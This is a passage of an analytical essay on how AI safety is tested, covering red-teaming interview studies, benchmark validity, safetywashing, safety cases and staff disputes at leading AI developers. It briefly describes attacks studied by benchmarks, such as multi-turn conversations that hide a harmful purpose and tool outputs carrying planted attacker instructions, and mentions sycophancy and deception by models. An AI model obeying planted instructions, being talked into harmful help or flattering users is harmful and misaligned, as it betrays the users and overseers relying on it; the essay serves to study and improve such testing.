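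According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, the participants overlooked three things. Nineteen tested only single questions and answers, although a model that refuses a dangerous request at first may comply after a longer conversation that hides the purpose. Most ignored context, such as local law and language. When one participant asked a model in two languages whether long phone use would harm his eyes, the English answer was that he would inevitably ruin his sight, and the Chinese answer was that he need not worry. Few participants considered who the user was, so their tests did not distinguish between, for example, a child and a chemist.

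The interviewers specialise in human–computer interaction and recommend more work by specialists in that field. They acknowledge that this perspective shaped the study. They also looked for participants who had worked with text prompts and left out projects on security exploits, code and images, so they were bound to hear less about tests in which a model uses tools over many steps. Even so, the number of participants who tested single questions is striking, because the participants were describing their own published work.

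### Who was willing to talk

None of the four studies placed a researcher inside a leading AI developer to watch testers at work. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that companies' red teaming is often confidential, which limits fieldwork, and Gillespie and colleagues say that outsiders have little opportunity to study commercial red teams. Ali and colleagues observed industry workshops and training sessions, but people behave differently at a workshop than in a meeting about a launch.

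Confidentiality also affected who took part in the interviews. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. In Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study, 3 of the 16 people invited from industry accepted (19%), compared with 19 of the 60 others (32%). People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are. But those who know of the most serious problems may be under the strictest agreements.

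The interviews can show that a practice exists and how it works, but the samples are too small to show how common any of these practices are at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The companies' own records would be a better check on the testers' accounts, particularly successive drafts of a test plan with the reasons for each deletion.

### From a worry to a line in a report

An invented example can illustrate many of the choices interviewees described. A company offers schools an AI homework assistant. A teacher writes to say the assistant might make eating disorders worse among her pupils.

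The company first needs a category for the letter. Its taxonomy has none for eating disorders, so the test team files the letter under "self-harm" and defines the failure as helping a user to eat dangerously little. Someone is now responsible for the concern, the launch review covers it, and two testers can agree on what to look for. But the definition leaves out another case the teacher had in mind, in which a pupil mentions her weight every evening and gets a little praise each time she has lost some.

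Next, the team writes 20 requests for extreme diets, and a language model rewrites each in ten ways, which gives 200 prompts. The team can run them overnight and again on every new version. However, the 200 prompts contain only 20 ideas. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed made the same complaint about a well-known collection. Each of the team's prompts is a single message in which someone of unspecified age asks outright for something harmful. The prompts treat the user as an attacker, an idea borrowed from computer security, although the user is the person at risk here.

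The team then needs a scoring rule. Of the 200 answers, 176 refuse or give safe advice and 24 go along with the request. Of those 24, 12 contain a plan that someone could follow. If the team counts every answer that goes along, the attack success rate is 24 ÷ 200, or 12%. If it counts only usable plans, the rate is 6%. A written rule makes the scores consistent and lets a second team check them. There is a good argument for counting only usable plans, since a vague answer gives a pupil less to act on. But a pupil who is already ill might take any agreement as encouragement. The engineers might not know that, and the language model that does the scoring might not account for it.

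Engineers now want a pass mark. Ali and colleagues heard of engineers who responded to a fairness tool by asking, "Is it 80%? 85%?" The team chooses 90% safe answers because the previous version of the assistant scored 91%. If the team sets this figure before it sees the results, a product manager can't argue each failure away. But the figure is unrelated to the number of pupils who might be harmed. If pupils send 10,000 requests like these in a month, a model that gives a usable plan 6% of the time will give 600 usable plans.

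The launch report has one line for each heading in the taxonomy. The self-harm heading also includes 800 prompts on other subjects, and the assistant answers 792 of them safely.

| What counts as a failure | Safe answers on eating | Result at 90% | Safe answers under "self-harm" | Result at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a usable plan | 188 of 200 (94%) | Pass | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | Pass |
| Any answer that goes along | 176 of 200 (88%) | Fail | 968 of 1,000 (97%) | Pass |

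An executive with ten minutes can read the line "Self-harm: 98% safe, pass" and compare it with last year's. The figure is correct, whether or not the prompts measure what the heading suggests. The choice between the two scoring rules decided the result for eating disorders but does not affect the reported result. The report does not mention eating disorders, so the teacher could not learn from it that anyone had acted on her letter.

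The company could preserve more of her concern by paying a specialist in eating disorders to hold 20 long conversations with the assistant while playing a pupil, and reporting the results on a separate line with extracts. This would take weeks, cover far fewer cases and be hard to repeat for each new version. A company that releases a new version every month would probably run the 200 prompts each time and bring in the specialist only occasionally.

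## Whether safety tests measure what their names say

A report line such as "Self-harm: 98% safe" can be correct and still reveal little about self-harm. A test has *construct validity* if its scores reflect what the test is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that a model that scores well on an "intelligence" benchmark with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent. If the benchmark has low construct validity, the score may be irrelevant or misleading.

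Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, and their figures show how much can depend on a benchmark's name. Three of the four test a model as an *agent*, which carries out tasks with tools such as email. In AgentHarm, a user asks the agent to do a harmful task with several steps, and the safety score is 1 minus the share of the task it completes. In InjecAgent, the user's request is innocent but a tool returns text containing an attacker's instructions, and the score is the share of attacks that fail.

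| Model | AgentHarm score | Rank | InjecAgent score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 1 | 0.32 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 2 | 0.87 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 3 | 0.94 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)].

The differences are −2, 0 and 2, so ρ = 1 − 48 ÷ 24 = −1, the lowest possible value. These three models are an extreme example, but across all 18 models that completed the main benchmarks, the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Averaging the two scores would put o3-mini first, even though it came first on neither test.

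The two tests can disagree and both be valid, because they measure different things. AgentHarm measures whether an agent goes along with a harmful user, and the other test measures whether it follows planted instructions. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails should care a good deal about the second result, and a single "safety" score would hide it. AgentHarm also wrongly gives an agent that tries to do harm and fails the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, so some of its high score may be due to incompetence. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped build AgentHarm, so a company's commercial interests do not explain this fault.

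Since the 1950s, psychologists have assessed construct validity by checking that a test agrees with other tests of the same property and does not agree too closely with tests of different properties. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 AI benchmarks. AgentHarm does reasonably well on the check for agreement. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between its scores and those of a separate test of compliance with disguised harmful requests. This supports reading AgentHarm as a test of harmful compliance, which is narrower than safety.

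Sometimes the scoring rule is at fault. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction p of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. F1 is a standard measure in machine learning, and habit probably explains its use here better than computing time does, since a score that also credits correct "safe" labels takes no longer to compute.

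### Faults in 210 benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, counted such faults on a larger scale. They searched preprints and papers from the main machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences for "benchmark" together with words such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "red teaming". They used Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, which includes tests for bias. They then read the benchmarks in batches. After about 160 they found no new kinds of practice, and they continued to 210 to make sure.

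| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of data | 186 | 89% |
| Does not distinguish degrees of severity | 174 | 83% |
| Covers only known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass or fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Does not document its blind spots | 138 | 66% |
| Tests single exchanges, not conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Does not base its definitions on an outside framework, law or standard | 131 | 62% |

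Reading until nothing new turns up is a good way to find kinds of fault, but it does not produce a random sample. Yu and colleagues call the counts indicative.

Fixed data and single exchanges are cheap and easy to automate, so their use seems to come from working practice. But fixed data also lets two laboratories compare results, which any tester would want. Testing only known risks is partly unavoidable, because nobody can write a question about a harm that nobody has imagined. Still, thirty-three benchmarks searched for new forms of known risks, for instance by having a program keep altering its attacks. Only five brought in problems already well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as the way models get worse on unfamiliar data. Leaving those problems out looks more like a failure to read other fields than a limit on what anyone can know.

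Severity is hard for anyone to rate, since comparing a racial slur with a recipe for a bomb requires a value judgement. Yet trauma medicine and computer security have agreed on severity scales, and of the 36 benchmarks that distinguished degrees of harm, only 14 came with a principled reason for their scale. Documenting blind spots takes little money and no new science.

Pass rates also leave out how often a situation arises. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

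expected exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category.

Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests for sexual content (81%) and for violence or extremism (85%), but sexual content was far more common in a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. The formula gives about 1,150 exposures per 100,000 queries for sexual content, 120 for violence or extremism, 7 for hate speech and 1 for self-harm. (A table in the paper's main text swaps the figures for sexual content and violence, but the appendix gives them correctly.) These figures don't measure severity, and the people in the public collection may not be typical users. Developers could correct this fault more easily than academics or government testers can, because they hold records of what their own users ask.

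The correction also changes what the test measures. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. On suicide attempts that caused injury, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mainly because the estimate used market shares of 59% for OpenAI and 3% for Anthropic. A parent choosing a chatbot would want to know the failure rate, whereas a health department might care more about the total burden, and either figure could reasonably be called "safety".

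The review draws on research papers and does not separate benchmarks built by developers from those built by others, so it is poor evidence that selling a product causes the faults. A doctoral student with a small budget and a conference deadline also has reasons to use a fixed list of single questions.

### Commercial pressure and the limits of testing

The case for commercial influence comes mainly from critics. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly criticise benchmarks. The team, from the European Commission's research centre, started with well-cited critiques and followed the citations in both directions, drawing on fields from cybersecurity to ethnography. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, which cover problems such as badly documented data, poor incentives, weak construct validity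 and gaming of results. They conclude that commercial and competitive pressures often favour top scores over wider social concerns.

The reviewers selected critical papers, so their review can show what people object to but not how common the faults are. They also followed citations, which tends to find papers by people who have read each other. Still, the incentives the review describes are plausible. Benchmarks are cheap enough for developers to run throughout training, and companies will spend heavily when a score brings publicity. OpenAI spent an estimated several hundred thousand dollars on computing to score well on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. The European Union's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, so a test with low construct validity can affect a company's legal duties.

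Much of the pressure to automate testing also exists outside companies. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) comes mostly from organisations that do not develop general-purpose models, including Britain's National Physical Laboratory. It attributes the reliance on fixed data and tightly constrained tasks to the need for scale, and notes that testers often use language models as judges because some qualities are hard to analyse at scale. It calls for more field tests of how people use AI and what happens afterwards. A government institute with many models to test would face the same choice between depth and coverage.

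Uplift studies, which compare people who use a model with people who do not, come closer to measuring what a threshold for dangerous capabilities describes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Such trials can take months, while new models appear much faster. Experimenters also cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to use a harmless substitute task and cannot check directly whether its results predict those of the real one. Independent testers would face the same difficulties.

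Other faults are easier to fix. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Companies of that size could pay for more participants. Outside these companies, researchers who study how people work with AI have largely ignored malicious tasks, so they offer few better studies to follow.

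The choice of measure matters here as well. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it.

They suggest, for example, that a study should be large enough to detect a ratio of 5. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% has a ratio of 5, while one that raises it from 20% to 80% has a ratio of only 4, even though it adds 150 times as many percentage points.

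### Safety scores that follow general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), mostly at the Center for AI Safety, asked whether safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. If they do, a company can train a larger model and present its better score as progress on safety, without having done anything specific to make it safer. The researchers called this *safetywashing*.

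They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's scaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights,

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with every safety score oriented so that higher meant safer.

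| Test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising models that outperform people | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past refusals | −0.31 |
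| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the first four tests are hard to distinguish from tests of capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem, including ETHICS, which two of them had helped to create.

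A high correlation with capability does not prove that a test is invalid. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, in which case TruthfulQA measures something valuable that ordinary progress will improve anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues accept this possibility and recommend that safety researchers work on something else in that case. WMDP follows capability very closely because it tests knowledge, but they consider it safe from safetywashing because more capable models get worse scores. Their method therefore identifies scores that a company could pass off as safety progress, but it does not test construct validity.

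Their clearest example of a misleading measure concerns *calibration*, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is better when it is lower. In its simplest form, for a model with accuracy a and constant confidence c,

Brier score = (a − c)² + a(1 − a).

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is right half the time and its stated confidence is always 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Another model is right 90% of the time, but its stated confidence is always 80%. It is less well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. When the researchers compared language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based on the first part alone correlated at 0.20. Both measures are equally easy to compute, so neither effort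 nor the difficulty of the subject justifies using Brier scores to compare different models' calibration.

Ren, Basart and colleagues attribute safetywashing to the reputation of safety teams, public relations and the wish to win grants, but correlations cannot test any of these causes. Their better evidence about developers concerns the misuse of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Some BBQ questions include text that says who did something, and others do not. The benchmark's creators included the first kind for comparison, since a model can answer them by reading carefully. According to the study, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on this first kind as a safety metric. Of the faults in these studies, this comes closest to supporting the truth claim, because a developer's use of a test made its statement about safety unjustified. It does not show whether the company meant to mislead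 anyone.

The link between safety and capability looks less uniform in later studies. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Higher scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47), but the correlation shrank to −0.03 once the researchers removed the average for each model and each language.

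Wang, Han and colleagues found that a safety test's correlation with general knowledge could depend on how they scored the test. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, but accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, so even correlations based on a few dozen models should be treated with caution. They also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to another. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety scores separately from capability, although the researchers ran each test once per model and call their results exploratory.

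### What AI developers borrowed from nuclear safety

The safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, is much older than AI benchmarks. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, and other industries, including aerospace, followed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how these industries use it. Engineers list the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They change the design to remove a hazard or reduce its risk, then record the risk that remains and who has accepted it. In Britain they must keep reducing the risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The work starts with the design and continues until the plant or aircraft goes out of service. Manufacturers also run tests, such as how an engine copes with bird strikes, but passing tests is not enough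 to show that an aircraft is safe.

People working on AI kept the structured argument, the supporting evidence and often the diagrams that connect them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their frameworks. According to Feakins and colleagues, they mostly dropped the work before release. A typical AI safety case starts with a finished model and argues that tests found no dangerous capability. It also tends to cover fewer hazards. One influential proposal considers only harms that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and the critics ask whether a wrongly specified goal is a hazard only when it causes harm on that scale.

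The papers that brought safety cases to AI justified them by their use in nuclear power, aviation and similar industries. The critics conclude that, without the methods those industries use, this justification fails and developers should describe what they do as presenting evidence at release. They would prefer to restore the methods, for example by having developers log hazards and record what they did about each one during training. Otherwise, they warn, safety cases may become "paper safety", documents used to approve a decision somebody has already made. The critics specialise in safety assurance, so their recommendation would also increase demand for their own expertise.

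Defenders can reply that AI lacks the failure data the older method depends on. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of many similar pumps, but nobody has such records of how often models deceive their developers, and the next model may behave differently. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods may not work well for frontier AI. The researcher Roel Dobbe goes further and argues that probabilities may be the wrong tool because AI failures arise from interactions among people, organisations and software. Yu and colleagues answer that failures in nuclear plants and aircraft also arise from such interactions, and that engineers in those fields treat the probabilities as approximate and add safety margins.

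The lack of data is a good reason not to put a precise probability on deception, but it doesn't justify leaving out the design history. A company can record why it kept virology papers in its training data without knowing any failure rate.

The focus on release suits companies, since that is when they decide whether to sell a model. But researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which sells nothing, have written safety-case outlines that build on the same framework. The institute tests models that others have trained, so it may know little about the design decisions that a full safety case would cover, and could omit them too without any commercial motive. OpenAI's newer review, which takes place before staff begin using a model, extends the safety case to an earlier stage, but not to the decisions a company makes before training starts.

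## Disagreement within and between developers

Researchers, testers, lawyers and executives all contribute to decisions about a risk list, and they may want different things from it. Saying that OpenAI dropped persuasion to protect its releases attributes a single purpose to all of them. This shorthand is often harmless, but it can hide why a category was added or removed.

### Three ways to explain a decision

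Most people explain a government's actions as they would a sensible person's, by looking for a goal that makes the actions reasonable. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) proposed two alternatives. He imagined someone watching a chess game on a screen, unable to see who moves the pieces, and assuming that a single player is trying to win. After several games, the moves may look more like the work of separate departments, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or like the result of bargaining among several players who share control of the pieces and want different things.

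Routine matters because leaders mostly choose among options that departments have prepared for them. In October 1962 President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a small air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Air Force planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and concluded that only extensive bombing would be enough. A week later, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days. The missiles, Allison wrote, were "mobile in the sense that small houses are mobile". Once officials had reclassified them as "movable" and drawn up detailed plans, the small strike became an option. The missiles were real, but a category from the Air Force's planning habits had narrowed the president's choice. The case illustrates the definition claim outside AI.

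In the bargaining explanation, the leaders themselves disagree, and the result may be something that none of them intended.

Allison acknowledged a debt to Richard Cyert and James March, whose *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) applied similar ideas to companies. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their premise that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". They saw a firm as a coalition that managers hold together, often by making promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. A safety framework could contain such promises to researchers who might otherwise leave. Cyert and March also expected staff to slant information to influence decisions, and managers to discount it accordingly, so even an accurate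 warning from a safety team may have little effect.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of Allison's three explanations and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that even the revised edition of Allison's later book did not explain the crisis. Allison himself called his propositions about organisations loose tendencies. They are more useful for deciding which records to look for than for predicting what a company will do.

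### The removal of persuasion, explained four ways

OpenAI's decision of April 2025 to drop persuasion from its list looks different under each explanation.

| Explanation | Why persuasion left the list | Records that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One rational actor | The company compared ways of reducing the harm and judged that other policies would work better | An internal analysis comparing them |
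| Routine | Persuasion tests did not suit a release process built on fast, automated testing | Test schedules, and signs that persuasion scores had never changed a release |
| Bargaining | People who wanted a shorter list won, or gave up something in return | Rival drafts, and objections from particular staff |
| Coalition | The category was a promise to a group whose support managers no longer needed | The departure or transfer of people who had asked for it |

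OpenAI's published reasons are of the rational-actor kind. Official reasons usually are, since a company will hardly announce who lost the argument.

Some later events fit the other explanations better. In 2026 OpenAI covered harmful manipulation in its governance framework but still left it out of the Preparedness Framework. This would be odd if OpenAI acted as a single decision-maker, but less so if different staff wrote the two documents for different readers. Staff departures are weak evidence for the coalition explanation. Several leading safety researchers, including Lilian Weng and John Schulman, who went to Anthropic, left OpenAI in the year before it dropped persuasion, but there is no public sign that any of them had championed the category.

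A group may also reach a decision without having a single reason for it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied how this happens when people vote. For example, a panel of three might have to decide whether to track persuasion under rules that require a tracked harm to be both severe and measurable.

| Panel member | Is the harm severe? | Is it measurable? | Track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
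| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the panel thinks the harm from persuasion is severe, and a majority thinks it is measurable, yet the panel votes two to one against tracking it. The panel therefore cannot truthfully name a criterion that persuasion failed. If the members had voted on each criterion and let those votes settle the decision, they would have kept persuasion on the list without anyone changing their mind. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anything like this happened there, but it is one innocent way a company could publish an explanation without naming the criterion a harm failed.

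### The split between OpenAI and Anthropic

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. According to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, while some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach. Her account complicates the common description of the split as one between caution and speed. In a 2024 podcast interview, Amodei denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason he left, and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision.

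On this account, the two sides disagreed so strongly about priorities and whom to trust that one side founded a rival company. The disagreement is barely visible in the categories of danger the two companies list. Both companies' frameworks later covered biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, and by 2025 both also covered cyberattacks.

### The teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways for people to control AI far more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved it. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports Leike's public accusation that safety culture had taken second place to "shiny products". He also complained that his team had struggled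 to get computing power. He and OpenAI disagreed about priorities, since the company continued to say that loss of control was a serious danger. Leike then joined Anthropic, so his later remarks about OpenAI come from a competitor's employee.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October, when its leader Miles Brundage left. Brundage later became the first author of the auditing proposal whose four headings leave out structural risks. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the seven members of a third team to other jobs. The Mission Alignment team's task was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, rather than to make models behave as intended, as its name might suggest. Whether it counts as a safety team depends on what one means by safety, and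 journalists have counted differently.

They have also disagreed with OpenAI about whether the next closure took place. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks named in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI denied this. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. As TNW points out, both sides describe much the same arrangement, but they differ over whether to call it a team.

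The three fields that the spokesperson named are the three tracked categories in OpenAI's 2025 framework. The list is more than a year older than the reported reorganisation, so here the categories seem to have shaped the organisation. Critics of developers rarely mention this form of the feedback claim. This influence could make the list harder to change. A leader responsible for cybersecurity has every reason to keep cybersecurity on the list, but the spokesperson mentioned nobody whose job is to argue for a fourth category. Jain or the company's Safety Advisory Group may do so.

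TNW also gives the case for this arrangement. People can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, and specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. But it may be unclear who is responsible for a danger that crosses two fields, and outsiders can no longer point to one team that should have warned of it. The published accounts do not settle which effect is larger.

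### Resignations and letters

Several people in senior safety and ethics posts left OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had stayed less than a year. Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team, also left. The reports of their departures don't give reasons, so the departures can't be assumed to be protests. People also leave companies for better offers, after a reorganisation or because they are tired.

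Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as the company began to test advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in an essay for the *New York Times*. She argued that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and their beliefs, and that advertising based on that record could manipulate them. She objected to a commercial decision, but her objection also shows a limit of Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation. That threshold concerns people who misuse a model, and would not obviously cover a company that earns money by influencing its own users.

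NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. Giving up money is good evidence of his sincerity, but not evidence that he was right.

Eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They named dangers from entrenched inequality to human extinction, but did not ask any company to change its own list of dangers. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not to punish staff who go public when those channels fail. Weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, former staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

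The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at those two companies signed a letter in early 2026 urging their employers to resist similar pressure. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the work that Anthropic had refused. The employees were defending the position of Anthropic's management, so the disagreement over military use was within OpenAI and Google as well as between them and Anthropic.

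*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is the largest of these letters. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employed by companies that build frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). It urged the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools would be used to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but the letter did not ask for a pause.

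Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter, so it was not a revolt against management. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it also hoped to help develop such tools. Any disagreement was about what governments should prepare for first.

These people disputed priorities, customers, advertising and the right to speak, but they argued strikingly little about categories. None of the letters asked a developer to add a danger to its framework or remove one. Staff may broadly agree about the lists, or they may settle disagreements in comments on drafts, which outsiders cannot see. A missing category may also attract too little interest to prompt a public letter. We cannot tell from this evidence which of these explanations is right.

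People who leave or sign letters are also not a representative sample of the staff. Suppose a hypothetical company has 500 researchers, 50 of whom think it neglects safety. In one year, 20 of these critics leave, and 20 of the other 450 researchers leave for ordinary reasons. Critics then make up half of the people leaving but only a tenth of the staff. If only the critics write essays about leaving, readers will see only criticism.

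The risk of speaking publicly also differs. Six of the 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn* withheld their names. Two years later, a researcher at Anthropic could sign *Pacing the Frontier* alongside the company's chief executive. The rise from 13 signatures to 1,324 therefore does not measure how far concern spread, and nobody has published the number of employees who could have signed and did not. Silence is just as hard to interpret. A former OpenAI employee who said nothing before May 2024 might have been content, or might have wanted to keep their shares.

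### How far the companies differ

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers the broadest recent comparison of companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains closest to their own fields and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. If Gₖ is the average of the reviewers' grades for domain k, on a scale where A+ is 4.3 and F is 0,

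overall score = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G₆) ÷ 6.

The table gives the overall results and the grades for three of the domains.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | C- | F |
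| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is more than half the scale, so a single sentence describing all nine companies' safety work would be misleading. Small gaps mean much less. OpenAI lost its C+ from the previous edition by scoring 0.02 below the 2.3 boundary. The order also changes with the domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta on current harms, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment.

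The institute's own choices affect the result. It gave existential safety its own domain, though it acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not address the subject explicitly. All domains have equal weight, and this one lowers every company's average, though the top four would keep their order without it. Two information-sharing indicators cover whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call the institute organised in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. A company can therefore score lower for declining to cooperate with the institute. The frameworks domain uses indicators from SaferAI, so its broad agreement with the scores of Stelling and colleagues is not independent confirmation. Because companies control most of the evidence, the institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

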